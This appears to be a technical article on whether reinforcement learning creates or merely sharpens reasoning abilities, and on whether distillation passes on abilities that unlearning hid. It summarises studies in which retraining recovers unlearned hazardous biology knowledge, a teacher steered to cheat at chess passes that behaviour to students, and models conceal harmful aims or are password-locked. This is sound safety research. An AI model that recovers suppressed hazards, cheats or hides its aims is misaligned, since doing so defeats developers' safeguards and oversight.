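With 2 correct answers out of 16, each correct answer scores about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. Training raises or lowers the probability of an answer's tokens according to the answer's score. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

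A correct solution that the model never samples gets no direct reinforcement. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need a new way of reasoning provide no training signal.

Repeated rounds of training can still lead a model to solutions that it almost never sampled at first. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. It solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts, so a batch of 16 attempts will almost certainly contain no success. But it solves one-step problems 10% of the time, and training on those might raise its success at each step to 50%. It would then solve the five-step problem once in 32 attempts, and about 40% of batches would contain a correct solution to reinforce. This works only if the training includes easier problems or gives credit for partial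 success.

### Counting successes over many attempts

To find out whether training added an ability, researchers compare the model before and after training on pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of single attempts (pass@1) has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256). If training raises its single-attempt success rate to 80%, pass@1 rises by 79 points and pass@256 by only 8. The trained model is far more useful, but the original could already find the solution. Researchers call this sharpening, because training concentrates probability on answers the model already gave.

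Sharpening can also make a model lose solutions. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 1% of the time, and the trained model solves one of them 80% of the time and the other never. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 40%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%.

In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and average the following estimate over all problems:

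$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct one.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. For mathematics, their base models were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They compared these with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a set of maths and science problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at $k = 128$.

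The table shows the 7-billion-weight model's test results during training. Yue and colleagues trained it on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection, then tested it on 821 others from that collection and on MATH-500, an easier set of 500 competition problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
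| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

A model can get the right answer by luck if it has enough attempts. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing would succeed within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the base model had one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out an ambiguous case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the results were similar for programming, where a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

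The evidence that base models overtake trained ones is weaker than the evidence that they catch up. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms. At $k = 256$, the models trained with three of them matched or slightly beat the base model on Omni-MATH, and all six trained models slightly beat it on MATH-500. In each case, however, training raised pass@1 far more than pass@256.

Newer models show much the same pattern. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and tested it on 120 AIME problems. Training raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%, but pass@256 barely changed, going from 61.6% to 61.4%. For a model with 8 billion weights, pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 66.8%.

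Distillation had a different effect. Yue and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The distilled model beat the base model at every $k$. A teacher's text can contain solutions that the student would not have found by sampling.

### Tasks the base model could not do

The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from problems that a base model fails no matter how many attempts it gets. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL) improved a model on puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions, on which the base model had done poorly. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues cite this result but argue that training sets as large and varied as ProRL's make it hard to tell how a model found a new strategy.

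They therefore invented a programming language based on Manufactoria, an old puzzle game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in it. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because there were no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues then rewarded programs for each test case they passed. This produced a few complete solutions, in under 1% of attempts. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model made little visible progress for about 450 steps, and then its success rate quickly rose to nearly 100%.

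Zero successes in 12,800 attempts don't prove that the base model could never have solved a problem, since its average success rate could still have been as high as about 0.02%. But going from there to nearly 100% is hard to describe as revealing an ability the model already had. Credit for individual test cases worked like the easier problems in the five-step example, because it let training reinforce parts of a solution before the model could produce a whole one. (On-policy distillation avoids the lack of a signal in another way, since the teacher scores every token even if the answer is wrong.)

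However, reinforcement learning doesn't reliably produce new strategies. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that it improved models on the mathematical skills they practised, but that accuracy on problems that needed a different kind of strategy stayed near zero in most settings. Sun and colleagues also found that their models did well on harder versions of familiar tasks and on combinations of skills, but poorly on problems that needed an unusual approach.

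In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) controlled which strategies a model knew before reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers. Some problems asked for the result of a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They trained one copy of a small Qwen2.5 model to work forwards through the operations, another to work backwards, and a third to do either. This training used problems with two to five steps, and the reinforcement learning that followed used problems with six to nine.

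The copy that knew both strategies improved from 47.0% to 95.7% on the longer problems, mostly because it learned which strategy suited which problem. The forward-only copy stayed at about 11% on problems that asked for the starting number and never learned to work backwards. But the backward-only copy improved from 38.9% to 96.0% on those problems, so reinforcement learning greatly extended a strategy the model already had.

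Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar limit when they chained problems together. If the first stage of training included chains of two, reinforcement learning taught the model to solve chains of three to five. Without those examples, the model made no progress, although it could solve the individual problems. They note that this conflicts with a 2025 study by Lifan Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills it had learned separately. The conflict is unresolved, but both studies fit the idea that training builds on whatever the model can sometimes do.

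All these experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights and fairly narrow training, so they don't establish limits for larger systems. The best systems of late 2026 can solve much harder problems than any of these models, but determining how much reinforcement learning contributed would also require many samples from the same systems before that training.

### Getting the gains without training

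If reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model's probabilities, it should be possible to sharpen them directly. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, do this by raising the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$, usually 4, and sampling in proportion to the result:

$$p_\alpha(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha$$

This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. With $\alpha = 2$, the first opening gets a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and the second $3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so the first is more likely because it leads to the most probable solution. The equivalent low temperature squares the openings' total probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, which makes the second more likely.

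Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the sampling. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and tends to keep the more probable version. This takes about nine times as many tokens as writing an answer once. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the HumanEval programming problems and GPQA. They trained the comparison model only on mathematics.

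| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to the trained model on MATH-500 and beat it on HumanEval. But simply sampling the base model at a low temperature achieved two-thirds of the trained model's gain on MATH-500. Much of the apparent benefit of training therefore came from comparing the trained model with a base model sampled fairly randomly.

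In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) show that power samplers don't reach the intended distribution with a realistic amount of computation. A simple search that generated several answers in parallel and regularly kept the most probable ones achieved much the same gains. Fine-tuning models to match the intended distribution more closely gave inconsistent results. These findings undermine the theory behind power sampling, but base models still did much better without any information about which answers were correct.

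The method also seems to work less well on harder problems. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it recovered 18–27% of the gain from reinforcement learning on MATH-500, measured against sampling at a moderately low temperature. On the harder AIME problems, it did no better than taking the most probable token at each step. More of its answers ended in repetition or without a final result, so some of the failure may come from the sampler.

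Zhang and colleagues had more success with a hybrid. The base model wrote each solution, but wherever its most probable next token differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's choice. Replacing only 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain on AIME. But the average solution was over 6,000 tokens long, so about 250 of its tokens came from the trained model, enough to redirect the whole solution.

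One of those choices was the first word. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and making the base model do the same recovered 35% of the gain. Imitating the trained model's other habits didn't help. A fixed rule for inserting "Wait", a word that often comes before a check, lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. Using the base model's own top-ranked token at the points of disagreement also worked much less well than using the trained model's. Training had therefore changed which token the model ranked first at important points, not just made it more likely to choose the one it already ranked first. The base model could still produce most of the rest of the answer.

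### One example and thirteen numbers

As with ordinary fine-tuning, researchers can test for latent ability by training on only a few examples or adjusting only a few weights. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a Qwen2.5-Math model with 1.5 billion weights on a single problem about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. The model could already do nearly all of the sail problem, and the rewarded answer, 12.8, was slightly above the correct value of about 12.7.

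Training on one problem raised accuracy in all the areas tested, though one problem can't teach algebra, geometry and number theory. Wang and colleagues found that much of the gain, even with the full training set, came from fixing the format of the model's answers. Training that encouraged more varied output, with no reward for correct answers, raised accuracy by 27.4 points. The original accuracy of 36.0% therefore seems to have greatly understated what the model could do.

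In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) limited the size of the change instead. They trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which a fixed formula turned into small adjustments throughout a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while training the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised it to only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation uses a model's limited capacity on every detail of a solution, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

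Those 208 bits are far fewer than the 4,358 in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' program for the same test, so the model must already have had most of the ability. The starting score is uncertain, though, because another table in the paper gives the model 88.2% on GSM8K before this training. The results on harder tests are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the average score was 40.3% before this training, 50.1% after training 13 numbers and 55.2% after training all the weights. Training just 26 bytes of numbers therefore produced about two-thirds of the full gain. Llama models needed larger changes than Qwen models. Morris and colleagues think this may be because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

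### Rewards that carry no information

If training mainly brings out existing abilities, even a poor reward might work. Rulin Shao and colleagues tested this in 2025 by rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 from correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

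The review describes three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but a token at 0.9 has effectively no limit. Random rewards could then strengthen this model's existing tendencies, including its tendency to reason by writing code, which suits mathematics.

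A second explanation is that the model had memorised the test. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could complete the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama 3.1 model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards push Qwen models from reasoning towards recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that the problems it used for training do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen's training data. This helps to rule out memorised training problems, but the model could still have memorised the test questions. The paper instead links the gains to lower entropy, which makes the model more confident in its answers.

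The third explanation is that stronger models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers get a reward by chance. Presentation may also matter, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the usual test set-up probably underestimates the Qwen model's initial accuracy.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanations on copies of OLMo 2 saved during its initial training, using newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Early copies barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not with random ones. Copies saved after the model began training on more carefully selected data, towards the end, also made large gains in some runs with random rewards. A copy's starting accuracy poorly predicted how much it could improve. Two copies that both scored 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55%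 in their best runs with correct rewards.

The quality of the sampled answers doesn't fully explain the difference. Mao and colleagues trained an earlier and a later copy on the same answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier copy gained 0.6. With another set, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9.

In one test, they replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 training runs raised a model's score on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they removed the instruction as well, no run scored above 23%. Most runs with random rewards did much worse than the best one, and picking the best by its test score uses the correct answers. But choosing one run out of 32 supplies at most 5 bits of information, which is far too little to teach a model arithmetic.

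## Whether distillation copies abilities that a model has been trained to hide

Developers sometimes want to remove an ability from a public model, such as the ability to help make weapons. To do this they use unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge or abilities. Unlearning often keeps the ability out of the model's outputs but leaves it in the weights. If such a model is used as a teacher, its student might or might not acquire the ability.

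In principle, distillation shouldn't copy a hidden ability, because the teacher affects the student's training only through its probabilities. Suppose one teacher never learned to multiply, and another can multiply but gives exactly the same probabilities as the first on every input in the transfer set. If their students start with the same weights and see the same inputs in the same order, they receive identical updates and end up identical. Neither can have learned multiplication from its teacher. But this holds only if the two teachers' outputs match exactly, and it doesn't cover an ability that the student had before distillation began.

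### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Retraining an unlearned model on the removed facts usually brings them back quickly, but the retraining may have taught the model those facts again. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) avoided this problem by retraining on some of the facts and testing others. It used facts that are almost no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the 20th century. After a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights was made to unlearn all of them, it was retrained on 628 and tested on 157 others.

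They tried three unlearning methods. One raises the model's loss on the unwanted facts, another trains it on wrong answers, and the third, RMU, disrupts its activations when an unwanted topic comes up. With each method, the retrained model reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. Some of this is guessing, because the questions were multiple-choice. If the original model scored 80% and guessing gives 25%, a model that knew none of the facts would still reach 31% of the original's accuracy. 88% is far above that, so most of the facts must still have been in the weights.

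Facts the model had learned recently were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birth years of invented people, then used three methods to make it unlearn them. Two of the methods kept recovery below 35% after retraining. A model that had never seen these birth years scored 31.2% after the same retraining, so little of the knowledge can have remained. Tests that use freshly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it is for knowledge from pretraining.

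A low score on this test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If training suppressed each fact in a different part of the model's weights, retraining on some facts might not restore the others. The test also doesn't work for a skill such as coding, because training on one part of a skill improves the rest.

Newer methods have the same weakness. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested a standard method on questions about hazardous biology. Unlearning lowered accuracy to 26%, close to guessing, but retraining on only 60 examples raised it to 63%. With the paper's own defence, accuracy reached only 36%. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports much less recovery with a new method. Deeb and Roger defeated an earlier method designed to resist fine-tuning when they tried a wide range of training settings, so these newer results need testing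 against many kinds of retraining.

### The same outputs from different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is enough for unlearning to make a model's outputs indistinguishable from those of a model that never had the knowledge. They used small models trained from scratch. One model learned English and Korean, and Korean was the ability to remove. A second model, called the oracle, learned only English. In a parallel experiment, the model was meant to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division.

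They then distilled the oracle into two students, one starting from the bilingual model, which had already learned Korean, and the other from random weights. Both students matched the oracle's probabilities almost perfectly on Korean and English text. The researchers then retrained the oracle and both students on about 8 million tokens of Korean, under 1% of the amount of text in the bilingual model's original training. They tried ten learning rates for each network and used the best result.

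The student that had once known Korean relearned it quickly. The student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle did, and the arithmetic experiment showed the same pattern. Since both students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, the difference must have come from their starting weights. Distillation had changed what the first student did with Korean text but left the underlying ability largely in place.

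### Distilling an unlearned model

People who need unlearning don't have an oracle in practice, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress the ability, then distilled the result into a new network of the same size with random weights. One of their unlearning methods, MaxEnt, trains a model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens when it reads unwanted text. It raised the average loss on English only from 4.94 to 4.99, but on Korean from 3.5 to 12.4. A loss of 12.4 is almost exactly what a model would get by giving the same probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma, the Google model whose design they used. This teacher's soft targets for Korean text therefore contained almost no dark knowledge about the language.

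Students of unlearned teachers relearned the unwanted ability much more slowly than the teachers did, and some were nearly as slow as models that had never trained on the unwanted data. The retraining was intensive enough that even the arithmetic oracle, which had never trained on multiplication or division, reached about 50% on them.

How quickly a student relearned the unwanted operations depended on how well its teacher's unlearning had worked. In arithmetic, the original model scored about 87% on both the wanted and unwanted operations. After unlearning with MaxEnt, it scored 80% on the wanted operations and 1.3% on the unwanted ones. After RMU, it scored 62% and 6.8%. The student distilled from the RMU model relearned faster than the one distilled from the MaxEnt model, but still more slowly than the RMU model itself.

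This method saves labelling but not computation, since the student trained for as many steps as the original model. To train a model without the unwanted data, a developer has to search the whole training set for it, whereas the unlearning step used labels for less than 0.01% of the set. A developer who already planned to distil the model would also need little extra computation.

### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

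To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues also tried starting the student from a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher. They call this method UNDO. Each of the teacher's weights, $\theta$, becomes

$$\theta' = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise of the kind used to start a new network. With $\alpha = 0$ the student is an exact copy of the teacher, and with $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is a fresh network. Distillation then repairs the student until it has at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted tasks, or until it has gone through the training data once.

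They measured robustness as the share of the gap between ordinary unlearning and filtering the training data that UNDO closed:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Here $P$ is a model's performance on the unwanted task after retraining. For example, if retraining brought the unlearned model to 80% on multiplication, the filtered model to 50% and the UNDO model to 65%, $R$ would be 0.5.

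More damage made the student more robust, but repairing it took more computation. For language, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computation. For arithmetic, the benefit was meaningful only from about $\alpha = 0.55$. With $\alpha = 0.6$, repairs took about 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as filtering and used 60–80% of the computation. The amount of random noise mattered much less than $\alpha$, and simply shrinking the weights worked too.

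The results were less impressive on an existing model, Gemma 2, with 2 billion weights. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and no random noise, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and computer-security knowledge in every configuration tested. But accuracy on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell from 55% to 49%. With $\alpha = 0.35$ it fell to 37%, and with $\alpha = 0.6$ to 25%, no better than guessing. At $\alpha = 0.25$, other methods balanced robustness and general ability about as well. Lee and colleagues attribute the results to a lack of repair, since they could distil on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount in Gemma's original training. This is plausible given the results for smaller models, but nobody has shown that a large model would recover with more training.

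Fabien Roger, who co-designed the test with held-out facts, called the computation required "brutally expensive" in a discussion of the team's blog post, also titled *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Closing half of the robustness gap took around 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch. Roger thought one might have hoped for nearly complete removal with 1%. The researchers replied that companies may have faster ways to distil. They were surprised that distillation took about as much computation as the original training, and suggested that they had trained their original models too briefly.

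Roger also doubted that unlearning was essential to the method. He argued that one could instead train a classifier on the same small set of labels, use it to find the unwanted text, and leave that text out or replace its targets with noise. The researchers objected that a teacher's predictions on harmless text can still leak the unwanted knowledge. Roger thought that RMU, at least, would leave those predictions almost unchanged, and so wouldn't prevent such leaks either. Neither side had run the experiment to settle this, and no other team appears to have published a replication of the main result.

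### When harmless outputs give the ability away

In Behrens and Zdeborová's experiments, soft targets could leak memorised labels that were missing from the transfer set because the teachers' outputs for other examples still depended on those labels. This is consistent with the idea that a student won't learn what its teacher doesn't show. These teachers had not been trained to suppress anything, but the same thing could happen with an unlearned teacher if unlearning changed only its direct answers.

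The linear teacher from earlier has weights of 2 and −1 and answers "no" for the input (1, 3). Suppose a developer adds an exception that makes it answer "yes" for that input and changes nothing else. A student trained on the teacher's soft targets for (1, 0) and (0, 1) will still recover both weights, so it will answer "no" for (1, 3), the answer the developer tried to remove.

The blog post's discussion gives a more realistic example, in which a company has data centres in two places and the developer wants a model to forget one of them. Even if the transfer set mentions only the other place, the teacher may give both places a high probability after "The company's data centre is in", and its student will then learn both.

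*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* also mentions a preliminary test of such leaks with simple children's stories. The team removed the unwanted stories from the transfer set but did not make the teacher unlearn anything, and the student still learned to do well on them. The same procedure did keep a student from learning Korean, presumably because predictions about English text contain little information about Korean. *Continual Distillation of Teachers from Different Domains* (2026) also reports that students gained knowledge of subjects missing from their training data, though they tended to lose it when they moved on to another teacher.

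Making the teacher unlearn an ability before distillation doesn't always keep it from passing to the student. A footnote to the blog post describes making a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees, then distilling it into a small student. Retraining easily restored the ability in the student. The teacher probably uses its knowledge of trees in many stories, such as those about gardens or forest animals, so suppressing that knowledge everywhere is harder than suppressing knowledge of Korean.

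The leak should therefore be worst when the unwanted knowledge is closely tied to wanted knowledge and the student gets detailed probabilities for a large transfer set. A higher temperature might make it worse. Another of Lee and colleagues' unlearning methods raised the loss on Korean to 35, so the teacher gave the correct next token far less than an even share of the probability. If a teacher consistently does this, the unusually low probability helps identify the correct token. At $T = 1$, the temperature the team used, such tiny probabilities hardly affect the student, but a higher temperature would give them more weight. Nobody appears to have run a direct test, which would be to have a teacher memorise random labels, suppress some of them, and see whether a fresh student could recover those labels.

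### When the student starts from related weights

In subliminal learning, a student can learn to recognise digits from teacher outputs that have nothing to do with digits. This seems to be a more serious exception, but those outputs carried slight traces of the teacher's training, which a student with the same starting weights could use.

A teacher that has unlearned an ability could still pass it on this way if unlearning left such traces and the student started from the weights the teacher had before it learned the ability. Unwanted behaviour can pass between models with a common origin. In *Beyond Owls*, researchers steered a teacher to cheat by tampering with chess games, then trained students on its probabilities for number sequences. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. But this teacher cheated openly and had not been trained to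 hide the behaviour.

Starting the student from fresh random weights should greatly reduce this risk. *Beyond Owls* trained a student on text from a Qwen model that was good at counting letters. The student came from a different model family, and its accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. It was capable of learning the task, since direct training raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by the unlearning paper's first author, attributes the method's success to traits failing to pass between models with different starting weights. But some preferences do pass weakly between such models, so a fresh start is better seen as a strong protection than as a guarantee.

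The protection may also weaken as the student trains. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that small Pythia models hardly acquired a preference for bears at step 2,000 of their initial training but did acquire it by step 4,000. Pythia models train on about 2 million tokens per step, so this change came between about 4 and 8 billion tokens. Lee and colleagues' student language models trained on only about 2 billion, so their results don't rule out that a student could become more receptive in a longer distillation run. However, the bear experiment involved some probabilities for bear-related words as well as unrelated outputs.

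UNDO may be more likely to pass on a hidden ability, because its student starts from the teacher's own weights. In the Gemma experiment, the student's weights were the teacher's multiplied by 0.75, so their relative sizes were unchanged. Repairing such a student could restore the hidden ability along with the wanted ones. More damage still made students more robust, so any such effect was too weak to cancel the benefit of the damage. But when a lightly damaged student relearns the ability quickly, the ability may have survived the damage or come back during the repair. One could test whether the repair contributes by repairing identical damaged copies with two teachers, the unlearned model and an oracle that never had the ability. If the unlearned model's student relearned faster, its teacher's outputs must have helped to restore the ability. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

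*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* suggests that distillation into a fresh network might also help with a model that behaves well while concealing harmful aims, because the student would learn only the good behaviour. Password-locked models are a simple version of this case. If no prompt in the transfer set contains the password, the student is trained only on the weak answers and should learn only those. Developers who want to remove Korean or multiplication know what to look for in the teacher's outputs, but they might not know which prompts would reveal a concealed aim, or how it affects the teacher's probabilities on ordinary text.
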